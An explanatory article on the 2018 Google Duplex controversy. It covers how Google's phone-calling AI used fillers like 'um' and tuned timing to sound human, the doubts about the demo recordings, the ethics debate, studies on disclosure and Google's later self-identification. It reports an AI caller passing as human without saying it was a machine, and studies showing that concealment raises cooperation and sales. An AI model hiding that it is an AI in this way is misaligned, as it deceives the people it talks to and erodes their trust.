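# The Google Duplex controversy of 2018: AI phone callers that sound human

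## The May 2018 demonstration and how Duplex produced its human-sounding speech

Google Duplex is a system that phones businesses on a user's behalf to book a restaurant table or a haircut, or to ask about opening hours. Google introduced it on 8 May 2018 at I/O, its annual conference for software developers in Mountain View, California, where the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two calls. The caller's synthetic voice hesitated, said "um" and "mm-hmm", and never mentioned that it was a machine. People began arguing almost at once about whether this was deceptive, and within two days Google said the product would identify itself on calls.

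The name Duplex comes from telephony. On a "full-duplex" line, both people can talk at once, as Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service* explained, while a walkie-talkie carries only one voice at a time.

Pichai presented the system as a help to small businesses and told the audience that 60 percent of them had no online booking system. In its written announcement, Google applied that figure only to small businesses that rely on bookings. A user would tell the Google Assistant, the company's voice-operated helper, what to book and when. If the business took online bookings, the Assistant would book that way, according to CBS News' *Google's Duplex could make Assistant the most lifelike AI yet*, which first ran on the technology site CNET. Otherwise Duplex would place a call that the user never heard, and the Assistant would confirm the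 appointment by text message.

### The two recordings

According to The Singju Post's transcript of the keynote, Pichai introduced the first recording as the Assistant "actually calling a real salon", and after each recording he told the audience that the call was real. Scientific American's *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People, but I Can't Wait for It* printed part of the salon conversation. The caller wanted "a woman's haircut for a client" and, after an "um", asked for 3 May. When the receptionist asked for a second to look, the caller answered "Mm-hmm". Android Authority reported that the crowd "gasped, laughed, and hooted" at that sound. The salon had nothing free at noon and its nearest slot was 1:15, so the caller asked for anything between 10 and, "uh", 12. The receptionist found a slot at 10.

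The restaurant call went less smoothly. A male voice asked for a table for four on "Next Wednesday, the, ah, seventh". eWeek reported that the employee kept losing track of the day and the size of the party, and by Greenemeier's count, in a Scientific American podcast, the caller had to tell her three times that it wanted Wednesday. Skift's *Google Sees Robotic Restaurant Reservations in Our Future* (2018) recounted that the restaurant then said it took no bookings for fewer than five people. Duplex asked about the wait instead and signed off with a drawn-out "Oh, I gotcha". The call didn't produce a booking, but it was probably the better advertisement of the two, because Pichai singled out the question about waiting times as evidence that the system could cope when a conversation didn't go as expected.

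Neither recording included a disclosure that the caller was a machine. SiliconANGLE (2018) found nothing to suggest that the salon employee who answered had "any clue" she was not talking to a human. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrible" on Twitter. Any conclusion about what the people who answered knew is still an inference from how they sounded. Later that month, Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* noted that Google had not yet said whether the businesses knew they were speaking with a bot.

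Google seems to have begun making such calls at least six months before the public heard of them. A few days before the conference, it played CNET's reporter a different recording, 51 seconds long, in which Duplex asked for a table for two on Friday 3 November, a date that had last fallen on a Friday in 2017.

### From the recipient's words to a reply

Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, the engineers' blog post of the same day, described a chain of separate programs, a typical design for its time. A call went round the chain once for every turn in the conversation:

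1. Speech recognition software turned the call recipient's words into text.
2. A neural network combined that text with features of the audio itself, the history of the conversation, and facts about the task, such as the service the user wanted or the time of day.
3. From all this the system produced a reply, still as written text.
4. Text-to-speech software, which turns written text into spoken sound, read the reply aloud.

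The network in the middle was recurrent, a type that suits input of varying length. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* that the network analyses 10 or 20 milliseconds of signal at a time and carries the result into the next step, so it gathers information as the speech goes on. Google trained it on a collection of anonymised phone conversations, but Leviathan and Matias did not say how large the collection was or where it came from.

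The network needed the history of the conversation because short replies on the phone are ambiguous. "OK for 4" can mean four o'clock or four people, and the words that show which one may have come several sentences earlier. People also talk faster and less clearly to each other than to a machine, often over background noise, so the speech recognition made more errors. They also correct themselves mid-sentence, as in Leviathan and Matias's example of a business that began to list its hours for "Friday, Saturday, Sunday", stopped, and started again with Sunday alone.

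Google made this manageable by restricting the subject matter. Duplex worked only in what the engineers called closed domains, subjects narrow enough for them to explore extensively. In 2018 there were three: restaurant reservations, hair appointments and holiday opening hours. Someone who takes a restaurant booking will ask about the day, the time, the number of people and little else. Google trained a separate understanding model for each task, using a shared collection of conversations. Duplex could not handle a new kind of business without further training, and it could not hold a general conversation. Scientific American pointed out that it could phone a hair salon but not a nail salon or a dentist.

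When Google introduced Duplex to a new domain, experienced operators listened to its calls and corrected its behaviour as they happened, until the quality was good enough for them to stop. After that, the system monitored itself. If it detected a task it could not finish, such as an unusually complicated appointment, it signalled a call-centre operator to take over. Scott Huffman, the Google vice president in charge of engineering for the Assistant, told KQED that questions outside the task would also go to a person. In June 2018 Google said that about four in five calls needed no operator to take over.

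### Where the "um" came from

Duplex combined the two main methods engineers had in 2018 for making a computer talk. The older, concatenative method joins snippets of recorded speech. Earlier in the keynote, Pichai had explained that Google made the Assistant's existing voice this way, by stitching together recordings of a woman who spent months in a studio. The newer method generates the sound itself. Duplex did this with Tacotron, a Google model that converts text into a description of how it should sound, and WaveNet, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory that produces the raw audio. Combining the two methods let Google control intonation to suit the situation.

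Snippets of stitched speech may differ in pitch or pace where they join. These joins are one place where Google put speech fillers, sounds such as "um" or "mm-hmm" that carry no content. (Engineers call them disfluencies, a term that also covers repeated and corrected words.) According to Leviathan and Matias, the system added a filler when it combined "widely differing sound units". They did not explain why this helps, but a hesitation presumably gives the listener a reason for the change of tone. The salon recording appears to contain an example. Greenemeier noticed that "10 A.M." and "12 P.M." sounded distinctly different, like the spliced announcements of a bank's phone queue, and in the transcript the caller says "uh" between them.

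Duplex also put fillers such as "um" into pauses to signal that it was still processing, as people do when they need a moment to think and do not want the other person to take the silence for a dropped line.

Timing mattered for much the same reason. People expect an immediate answer after a simple "hello?", so when the system detected such a moment, it switched to faster but less reliable models for tasks such as recognizing speech or judging whether the other person had finished speaking. In extreme cases it used a quick approximation instead of waiting for the recurrent network, which brought the response time below 100 milliseconds. Google usually paired these approximations with a more hesitant reply, like that of a person who had not fully understood. Engineers also deliberately delayed some replies, because an instant answer to a very complex sentence sounded wrong. People who received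 these calls could not tell whether a hesitation reflected real uncertainty or computing time, or had been added for effect.

More reasons for the fillers emerged in June, when Google let reporters try the system. The reporter for Engadget (2018) explained that fillers also made corrections more polite, since "Um, actually, it's for five" is gentler than "No, five people". In the Ars Technica report that OSNews reproduced, Huffman called the "mm-hmm" on hold a "conversational acknowledgement". Baumann agreed that a well-placed "um" can signal that the important part is coming, but thought Duplex was probably just adding fillers in reasonable places, without any strategy. He also missed the steady "uh-huh, uh-huh" with which people show that they are following. That criticism is fair for times when the other person was talking at length, although Duplex did say "mm-hmm" when asked to wait,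 both in the salon call and in the live tests.

Leviathan and Matias reported that conversations with disfluencies sounded "more familiar and natural" in user studies, but they published no numbers. In *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, an Associated Press article, Nakashima (2018) described an early prototype with a computerised British male voice that filled an awkward silence with an off-key "Hello". People hung up on it. Huffman said the success rate rose "with every step" as the team made the voice more natural. This is good evidence that a natural voice got more bookings, but weaker evidence that the fillers helped, since the team was improving the whole voice and Huffman gave no separate figure for them.

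Research on listeners suggests that fillers, besides smoothing a conversation, can make a speaker seem less sure and a voice seem human. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with a filler in mid-sentence. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), researchers played people 16 clips of the kind a phone scammer might use. Half were human recordings and half were AI-generated, and several of the AI clips contained deliberate disfluencies and breathing sounds. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human, and five of the eight human clips for AI. They did not distinguish natural hesitations from synthetic ones. The clips were few and the voices were much newer than Duplex's, but the result fits what happened in 2018. Google's engineers added fillers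 to cover joins and delays, and listeners also treat those sounds as a sign of a person.

### Were the recordings genuine?

Google played recorded calls at I/O and had declined to give CNET a live demonstration beforehand. On 17 May, Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) described oddities in the recordings. Neither business gave its name when it answered, whereas all of the more than two dozen salons and restaurants Axios phoned did so immediately. There seemed to be no hair dryers or clattering plates in the background. Neither employee asked for a phone number or other contact details. Google would not name the businesses, even in confidence, and did not answer when Axios asked whether it had edited the calls.

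A source told Bloomberg that Google had edited some of the recordings to protect the identity of the businesses, which would explain the missing names. It does not explain why nobody asked for a phone number, unless Google cut that too. The lack of background noise proves little either way, since Axios had also called some businesses and heard none.

Google's post included a photograph of two Duplex engineers at a meal that the system had booked. Gruber (2018), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, asked his Twitter followers where it was taken. Twenty-two minutes later, one of them had identified the restaurant as Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, California, from the reflection of a neighboring sushi restaurant's sign in a picture on the wall. PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* reports that a man at the restaurant named Victor confirmed that Google had phoned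 and made the reservation. An employee also said that Google had given no notice of the call. So Duplex had made at least one real call to a restaurant that did not expect it. But Google's post listed that call separately from its other restaurant clips, and the confirmation does not cover the two recordings that Pichai played.

The live tests in late June did more to settle the matter. Google invited reporters to Oren's Hummus Shop in Mountain View and to a Thai restaurant in New York, and had them answer the phone as if they worked there. In the Ars Technica account that Gruber quoted, a Google employee collected booking details from the people in the room and typed them into a computer, and the phone soon rang, so nobody could have recorded those calls in advance. Duplex negotiated over the time with Ron Amadeo of Ars Technica, repeated what he had missed and waited while he wrote things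 down. It used a different voice on each call. When Engadget's reporter refused to book a party of four, as the restaurant at I/O had done, Duplex again asked about the wait.

Duplex could also fail. When the same reporter mentioned that Fridays were all-day brunch, it did not respond. Another reporter put on a thick accent and asked whether the diners would want the tiramisu, which had to be ordered ahead. The system excused itself and transferred the call to a human operator, who also had trouble with the question. Fortune's *Data Sheet—Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* (2018) reported that Wired's Lauren Goode was also transferred to an operator when she asked about allergies and a high chair. Engadget's reporter heard the voice turn robotic when it recited a phone number.

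These reporters all knew that software was calling them, so the tests could not show whether an unsuspecting employee would have noticed. Google also did not offer them a hair appointment, the task that drew gasps in May. Huffman conceded to CNN that the I/O demonstration "maybe made it look a little too polished".

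## Was it deception? The critics' case and the replies

The employees on the May recordings apparently did not know that software was calling them, unlike the reporters who tested Duplex in June. Within a day of the keynote, critics were calling this deception. Much of the later coverage quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. *Google's new voice bot sounds, um, maybe too real* (Wamsley, 2018), an NPR report, printed two of her posts of 9 May. In one, she objected that the Assistant was "pretending to be human" without disclosing that it was a bot, and that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" "to deceive the human on the other end". She was also horrified by the cheering in the room, and wrote that Silicon Valley was "ethically lost, rudderless and has not learned a thing". In the other post, she called Duplex "straight up" deliberate deception and argued that as machines get better at doing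 human things, people need a clear line between humans and machines and "reliable signals of each".

Thomas King, of the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a narrower accusation in TechCrunch. Black (2018) repeated it in *Google's assistant app is becoming convincingly human but some humans aren't convinced*. In his view, Google had apparently designed its tests "to deceive", since what they mainly set out to learn was whether people could tell Duplex from a real person. He could not see why Google had not studied the user's experience instead. But Leviathan and Matias described no test of whether people could tell the difference, and their user studies of the fillers did address experience, since they concerned how natural the calls sounded. King's description fits the stage demonstration better, since the audience laughed at the sounds that made the machine pass for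 a person. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had already proposed a law against machines that people could mistake for humans.

Critics made several complaints, and a reply to one often does not answer the others. The caller did not say it was a machine, and it imitated human hesitation. It took up the time of workers who had not agreed to take part. Calls like these could also make people distrust any voice on the phone.

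### Silence and hesitation

Nobody at Google argued on principle that Duplex should not disclose that it was software. Matias told CNET that it would probably tell people they were talking to a virtual assistant. Huffman suggested in Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) that it could introduce itself as the Google Assistant and say it was calling for a client. But he resisted giving it an obviously robotic voice because "people will probably hang up."

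Another Google employee compared Duplex to OpenTable, the online reservation service, and pointed out that nobody worries that OpenTable will dupe people by learning to do other tasks. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who feared that Duplex would soon hold conversations about everything, but it doesn't address concerns about disclosure, because a restaurant that receives an online booking knows it came through a computer.

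The designer Ryan Germick told a developer session on 9 May, "We don't want to pretend to be a human." He was discussing the Google Assistant, and the company had followed that rule by deliberately giving the Assistant no human life story. A user who asked where it was born might hear "I was born in a meeting". Bloomberg News took Germick to be disagreeing with Huffman. His remark is hard to reconcile with the recordings, although the two products put people in different positions. Someone who talks to the Assistant has chosen to talk to software and understands that such answers are jokes, while a receptionist taking a booking has no reason to ask a question that would reveal the caller is software.

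Google had a more substantial defence of the fillers. In an interview with The Verge that Gruber quoted, Huffman denied that they were there to trick anybody and said they "play a key part in progressing a conversation between humans". He cited pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. He also pointed out that people had hung up on the early prototype. But the prototype's voice sounded both bad and machine-like, and his account does not show which of the two put people off.

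In KQED's *Google's New Phone Assistant Sounds Eerily Human. Is That a Good Thing?* he gave a more awkward explanation, that a human-sounding voice, "ums" included, signals to the person taking the reservation that the call is not a scam. This explanation helps the critics more than it helps Google. The voice can reassure people only if they treat it as evidence of a real customer, and most of them would have assumed that the customer, or at least a human assistant, was speaking.

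Gruber thought it "disingenuous" to deny that the fillers were a trick, but he wasn't sure that the trick was wrong. He wrote that films also fool the eye by showing still images as movement, and that a restaurant loses nothing if a machine makes a call that a customer would have made anyway. The comparison with film is weak, since everyone in a cinema knows what they are watching. He made a better point when he asked why, if fillers are good for conversation, the Google Assistant doesn't use them with its own users, who know that it is software. Google could have answered that asking for the weather is not a negotiation, but the question shows how much of the objection to fillers depends on Duplex not saying that it is software. Bill Noble wrote on his blog *Meaning in Flux* that he wouldn't mind fillers from a voice he knew to be a computer, but that they felt like "an especially harsh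 betrayal" from one he took for a person.

### The workers and everyone else

The entrepreneur Anil Dash, whom Wamsley also quoted, said that people should only deal with a technology company's products with informed consent, and that Duplex failed this test "by design". The employees who answered were at work and could hardly ignore a ringing phone. They were also helping Google test how well its system worked. Timo Baumann, the speech researcher, told Scientific American that he did not know whether Google should be testing its AI on people who were unaware of it. He said the company needed the information, but there were "clear ethical implications".

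The usual reply is that the workers lost nothing. Steven Novella, an American neurologist and blogger, took a middle position in *AI Accurately Mimicking Humans* (2018). Taking Google at its word, he thought Duplex was meant to make people comfortable rather than to deceive them, and he likened the outcry to early reactions to in vitro fertilisation and genetically modified crops. He supposed he wouldn't care who had made a call if it went smoothly. But if he had been patient with a struggling caller that turned out to be bad code, he might feel cheated, because he had wasted courtesy on something that could not appreciate it when he could have been brisk. In the restaurant call that Google played in May, it was the employee who often misunderstood, and Novella thought Duplex handled the confusion remarkably well. He concluded that people might have a right to know, and he saw no downside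 to requiring full disclosure for the time being.

The worry about trust also applies to people who will never get a call from Duplex. The writer Stewart Brand argued that robotic voices should always sound synthetic. "Successful spoofing of any kind destroys trust," he wrote, as quoted in the Bloomberg story that TechCentral carried. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, made the same complaint about the demonstration, which implied that people could no longer assume a voice on the phone was human. Google could not fully answer this objection by changing its own calls, since other companies would build similar voices and some would not disclose that they were artificial. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes such a case, in which a voice calling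 itself Daniel phoned an ABC Radio host in Brisbane about selling property, and she needed several minutes to realise that it was not a person.

Some defenders expected the unease to pass. A column in Scientific American predicted that receptionists would get used to Duplex just as everyone got used to Siri, and Novella suspected that his own worries would look quaint in 20 or 30 years. They may be right about the unease, but people who get used to machine callers will also stop assuming that a human voice belongs to a human, which is the loss Brand described.

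### Intended or only foreseen?

Whether Google deceived anyone depends partly on how deception is defined. Under a strict definition, people deceive someone only if they intend that person to form a false belief. Under a looser one, it is enough that they foresee the false belief, could easily prevent it, and let it stand. Both definitions concern what the people who designed and approved the calls intended or foresaw, not the software's intentions.

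In the looser sense, the accusation is hard to rebut. Almost anyone in 2018 who heard a fluent, hesitating voice on the phone would have assumed it was a person, and Google must have known this. Quartz's *Google is trying to get computers to talk as awkwardly as humans* (2018) explained that Duplex had to sound more natural than Siri or Alexa because nobody told the people it called that it was a computer. The salon caller's request for a haircut "for a client" was true, but a human assistant would have said the same thing. One more sentence, saying that the caller was a computer, would have prevented the misunderstanding. Deception also requires that someone was fooled. The media scholar Simone Natale writes that the salon's representative believed she was speaking with a real person, which is very likely, if not certain.

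The strict sense is harder to apply. One test is whether the fillers would still have worked if the listener had known the caller was a machine. If an "um" makes a call easier to follow even for someone who knows this, the false belief is a side effect. If the "um" works only because the listener takes the caller for a person, the false belief is the means, and Tufekci was right to call it deliberate. Novella's distinction between comfort and deception does not settle this, because misleading people can be a way of making them comfortable.

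Google's conduct partly supports both readings. The company kept the fillers after it had added a disclosure, which would make little sense if their only purpose was to make Duplex pass for human. Huffman's remark about scams supports the opposite reading. The evidence from 2018 supports the claim that Google knowingly let people believe something false, but not that it added the fillers to make them believe it.

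### One booking call in four versions

Suppose a machine phones a restaurant to book a table. Its voice can sound human, with fillers such as "um", or plainly robotic, and it can either start by saying that it is an automated service or go straight to the request.

| Version of the call | Silence about being a machine | Imitated hesitation | Worker has not agreed | Trust in voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
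| Human-sounding, undisclosed | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Human-sounding, disclosed | Falls, if the worker understands | Mostly falls | Weaker: the worker can refuse | Partly stands |
| Robotic, undisclosed | Mostly falls | Does not arise | Weaker: the worker can refuse | Does not arise |
| Robotic, disclosed | Falls | Does not arise | Weaker: the worker can refuse | Does not arise |

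The call Google played at I/O sounded human and didn't disclose that the caller was a machine, and every objection applies to it. After Google added a disclosure but kept the voice, a columnist in Scientific American declared that there was no longer any concern about deceiving the receptionist. That was a little hasty, because a busy employee might easily miss one sentence when the rest of the call sounds human. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, asked KQED how many people would take in a statement like "I'm a robot". Brand would still have objected to the human-sounding voice.

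A robotic voice makes most of the disclosure unnecessary because it shows that the caller is a machine. But some people who cannot speak use synthetic voices on the phone, so a spoken disclosure is still useful. No version gets the worker's agreement before the phone rings. At most, the worker gets an early chance to hang up, which is what Huffman feared they would do.

### What disclosure costs

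Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured how people respond to being told that they are dealing with a machine. Their paper, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, framed the experiment around Duplex, although they had collected the data in December 2017 and January 2018, before Google unveiled Duplex. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. About half the participants played against another person and half against a learning algorithm. Within each half, the researchers told some players the truth about their partner and the others the opposite.

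Players cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans. A bot that passed as human did better than a real human, mostly because it kept cooperation steady while cooperation between people declined. When players knew it was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points and the advantage disappeared. What players were told about their partner made no significant difference in the first round, but it did by the second, whatever the partner had done. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no difference.

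The experiment applies only indirectly to phone calls, because no one in it heard a voice, and the players who took a bot for a human did so because the researchers had told them something false, whereas Duplex just didn't mention that it was a machine. But Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did identify a real problem with consent. A machine cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking reveals that it is a machine. If people want the smoother cooperation, they have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them in some circumstances. The researchers compared this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but admitted that hiding a machine may conflict with respect and dignity in a way that a blind audition does not. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded in Nature Middle East (2019) that the default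 in most situations should be "a right to know".

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from a bot or a human worker. The calls went to customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Bots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call reduced the effect, as did a customer's earlier experience with AI.

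This is the best evidence against Novella's view that disclosure has no downside. It probably overstates the downside for a call like Duplex's, because customers have good reason to be wary of someone selling a financial product, while a restaurant usually wants the booking.

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied calls more like Duplex's in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, uses a voice bot to phone drivers and offer them loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call, which varied in disclosure and in speech fillers, divided into filler words ("that, uh") and interjections ("mm-hmm", or the occasional "super"). Four of the six roughly match the four versions of the restaurant call, except that the plain version lacked fillers but was not deliberately robotic. The figures, from the online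 appendix, are differences in percentage points from the plain, undisclosed call.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers inclined to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, undisclosed | baseline | baseline |
| Plain, disclosed | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| With fillers, undisclosed | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| With fillers, disclosed | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Among the calls that disclosed the caller was an AI, those with fillers had a response rate about 13 points higher than the plain ones, and interest in the load was about 14 points higher. If fillers worked only by making people think the caller was human, disclosure should have removed most of that gain. This supports Huffman's defence of the "um" better than anything Google published.

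The results give less support to withholding disclosure. The abstract's suggestion that humanlike speech may counteract the negative effects of disclosure rests on comparing a disclosed call with fillers to an undisclosed call without them. When both calls had fillers, disclosure still lowered responses by 5.5 points, half the drop for calls without fillers. So some drivers stayed on the line only because they did not know the caller was a machine. Losing them may not have mattered much to the platform, since disclosure did not significantly reduce the share of drivers inclined to take the load.

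The wording of the disclosure is a weakness. In the sample calls that Xu and colleagues printed, the bot introduced itself with a Chinese phrase that literally means "intelligent customer service", then said "I am the dispatcher" in its next turn. A driver could easily have missed that the caller was a bot. If so, the experiment overstates how well fillers work on people who know they are talking to one. The calls also date from 2022 or earlier, although the paper was published later.

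Newer studies of AI calls offer less evidence about disclosure itself. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that phoned 104 adults. Seventy picked up, and 29 of those hung up during the introduction. The remaining 59 percent stayed past that point, compared with 42 percent in an earlier round, before the team made technical improvements. Because the quality of the interviewer differed between rounds, the comparison cannot show how many people left because it was a machine, but it fits Huffman's experience that a better caller loses fewer people. Researchers at the University of Cologne registered a trial, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), to test whether changing the opening sentence of automated customer service calls keeps more people engaged.

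The drawbacks of disclosure also depend on how many people would otherwise mistake the AI for a human. In the text-chat experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 percent of participants who saw no AI label knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so they could have learned very little from a label. But the radio host in Brisbane, who got no disclosure and heard a human-sounding voice, was in much the same position as the salon receptionist eight years earlier.

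## What the calls said about themselves, 2018 to 2026

Google had written about transparency before anyone complained. In the engineers' post of 8 May 2018, Leviathan and Matias called it "a key part" of giving users and businesses a good experience. They wrote that they wanted to be "clear about the intent of the call" and planned to experiment over the coming months to find the right approach. But a caller can make its purpose clear without revealing that it is a machine, as the salon caller had done.

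On the evening of 10 May, Google gave The Verge a firmer statement, which The Loop's *Google now says controversial AI voice calling system will identify itself* (2018) quoted. A spokesperson said Google was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system was "appropriately identified". Montgomery reported for BuzzFeed News, in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, that Google declined to say whether people would hear that an AI was calling, that it might be recording them, or something else. A spokesperson said the company didn't yet know how the disclosure would sound and needed to test how people responded to it.

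The Verge wrote that Google had "clarified" its plans, which is more accurate than calling the statement a reversal. Google had never announced that Duplex would keep quiet about being software, and Matias had already told CNET that it would probably identify itself. The statement made this a promise. It also made the company's record look better than it was. Google claimed to have said "from the beginning" that "transparency in the technology" was important, but the post of 8 May had not mentioned telling businesses that the caller was software. The backlash very likely explains at least the timing of the statement, but when BuzzFeed News asked whether the backlash had prompted it, the spokesperson only pointed back to its line about valuing the discussion.

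Google executives gave employees a more specific answer at a staff meeting later in May, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The executives said Duplex would introduce itself as the Google Assistant and, in certain jurisdictions, would mention that it was recording. They also assured staff that the team had been thinking about disclosure long before I/O. That may well be true, but it makes the lack of disclosure in the recordings harder to excuse.

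### The opening words

Reporters first heard upfront disclosure, which comes at the start of a call and before any business, in the live tests of late June. The table compares those openings with the May recordings and two later calls that journalists witnessed.

| Call | Who was calling | How the caller introduced itself | Mention of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings played at I/O, May 2018 | Software | No introduction | None |
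| Press test, June 2018 | Software | "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call" | Yes |
| Google's sample call, June 2018 | Software | "I'm the Google Assistant", then "This automated call will be recorded" | Yes |
| Cafe Prague, San Francisco, November 2018 | Human operator | "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded" | None |
| Bowl'd Korean Rice Bar, Albany, California, May 2019 | Software | As Google's automated booking service | Yes |

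Nakashima reported both June versions for the Associated Press. In each, listeners could tell that the caller was a machine mainly from the word "automated". The introduction Huffman had suggested in May lacked that word, so someone who had never used the product might have thought the caller was a human assistant who worked at Google. Even the June wording gave the listener little time to take this in. In the press test, the caller went straight from the recording notice to "Um, can I book a table".

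In November 2018 Google began offering Duplex to some owners of its Pixel phones in San Francisco, New York, Atlanta and Phoenix. The technology site VentureBeat filmed the call to Cafe Prague, which seemed to break Google's promise that Duplex would identify itself. The Verge objected that Duplex "never identifies itself as a robot" and contrasted the call with Google's promotional video from June, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls*. The trade site Voicebot also assumed the caller was software. Its article, *Video Shows Google Duplex Making a Real Restaurant Reservation*, admired how natural the caller sounded. When asked the size of the party, the caller answered "It's for two people", where a machine might have said "two", and ended the call with "Bye-bye".

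The caller sounded natural because he or she was a human operator. The same Verge report explained that operators placed some Duplex calls, including VentureBeat's, and did not necessarily mention the Assistant or automation, because those calls weren't automated. The best-known supposed example of Duplex failing to disclose that it was a machine was therefore a call made by a person, and it doesn't show whether the automated calls included a disclosure. The Verge understood that software made most of the calls in this trial, but the excerpt gives no opening line from any of them.

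The first well-documented automated call to an actual restaurant came in May 2019, when New York Times reporters watched Duplex phone Bowl'd. Duplex introduced itself much as it had in the press test eleven months earlier. Google appears to have kept its promise when software placed the call, but the evidence is limited to one real restaurant and a handful of staged calls.

### Recording, and how a business could refuse

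Google added the recording notice for a separate, legal reason. Several US states forbid recording a phone call unless the people on the line consent, a rule usually called two-party consent. Voicebot counted 12 such states, including California. It reasoned that Duplex had to record calls to analyse speech as they happened, and that even a recording Google discarded after a few moments would legally count as a recording. Google first told Voicebot that it would not offer Duplex in those states, but later decided to operate there and announce the recording.

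The announcement doesn't ask for a yes. The caller gives notice, and the person who carries on talking has, by implication, agreed. Voicebot pointed out that the Cafe Prague caller spoke the notice quickly and moved to the request without a pause, which makes people likely to answer the question and pass over the rest. (The hostess there had agreed to take part in the demonstration, so her own consent wasn't in doubt.)

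The recording notice does not by itself tell the listener that the caller is a machine. A human call centre might give the same warning, and the Cafe Prague operator gave it without suggesting that a machine was involved. In the June press test, the caller said it was recording because it was an "automated booking service", which did reveal the automation. In November, the only reason the caller gave for recording was that the call came from Google, so the notice no longer told the listener that the call was automated.

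During the press tests, an Associated Press reporter playing a restaurant employee asked what would happen if they didn't want the call recorded. "Ok, uh we'll call you back on an unrecorded line," Duplex replied. A human operator phoned within minutes, finished the booking and said Google would opt the restaurant out of future Duplex calls. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Nakashima he was "deeply encouraged" by the upfront disclosure and that it would be great if a human calling back became the norm.

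This handled consent better than anything in the May recordings, because the person on the phone could refuse the machine and still take the booking. But Google had arranged the demonstration for the press and had staff ready to call back. The operator also went further than the reporter had asked, since someone who objects to a recording does not necessarily object to all later calls, which may bring a restaurant customers. Opting out online also had a drawback, because Duplex would no longer update a business's details on Google Maps after checking them by phone.

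Google's current help page for businesses lists two ways to refuse automated calls. The owner can turn them off in the business's Google profile settings, or whoever answers can say something like "Please stop calling my business." The spoken option matters more for the workers whose consent critics worried about in 2018, since a waiter or receptionist may have no access to the profile. Businesses that opt out may still get occasional calls from people at Google checking their details.

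According to the page, Google also monitors and records the calls. Google offers the customer-request service only in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. It gives no reason for those exclusions. Laws requiring everyone on a call to consent to recording can't be the whole explanation, because California has such a law and isn't excluded.

### The caller who was not a robot

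Google had extended Duplex to 43 states by March 2019, according to Voicebot's *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019). Two months later, Brian X. Chen and Cade Metz tested it for The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). At Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California, the phone showed "Google Assistant" as the caller, and a waiter named Jimmy Tran heard a man with an Irish accent ask for a table for two. When asked whether he was a robot, the man laughed and said, "No, I'm not a robot."

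The caller was telling the truth when he denied being a machine. Tran had thought he sounded "perfectly human", and Google confirmed that he was a person working in a call centre. The worry in 2018 had been that people would take a machine for a human, but this call raised the opposite doubt, and the reporters needed Google to settle it. The restaurants knew about the test before they picked up, so they were naturally suspicious, but the caller ID would have encouraged suspicion anyway.

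Google told the paper that people started about 25 percent of Duplex calls and the software started the other 75 percent. A person stepped in during about 15 percent of the calls the software started, or roughly 11 percent of all calls (0.75 × 0.15). The software therefore handled about 64 percent of all calls from beginning to end (0.75 × 0.85). Android Authority (2019) reported that, according to Google, a bot conducted roughly 75 percent of calls, which presumably includes those a person later had to join.

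A year earlier, Google had said that Duplex completed four out of five tasks without human intervention. The comparable figure for 2019 is 85 percent, a small improvement, if Google had counted only calls that the software began. If it had counted all calls, the figure is 64 percent, which would mean that Duplex came to depend more on people as it spread.

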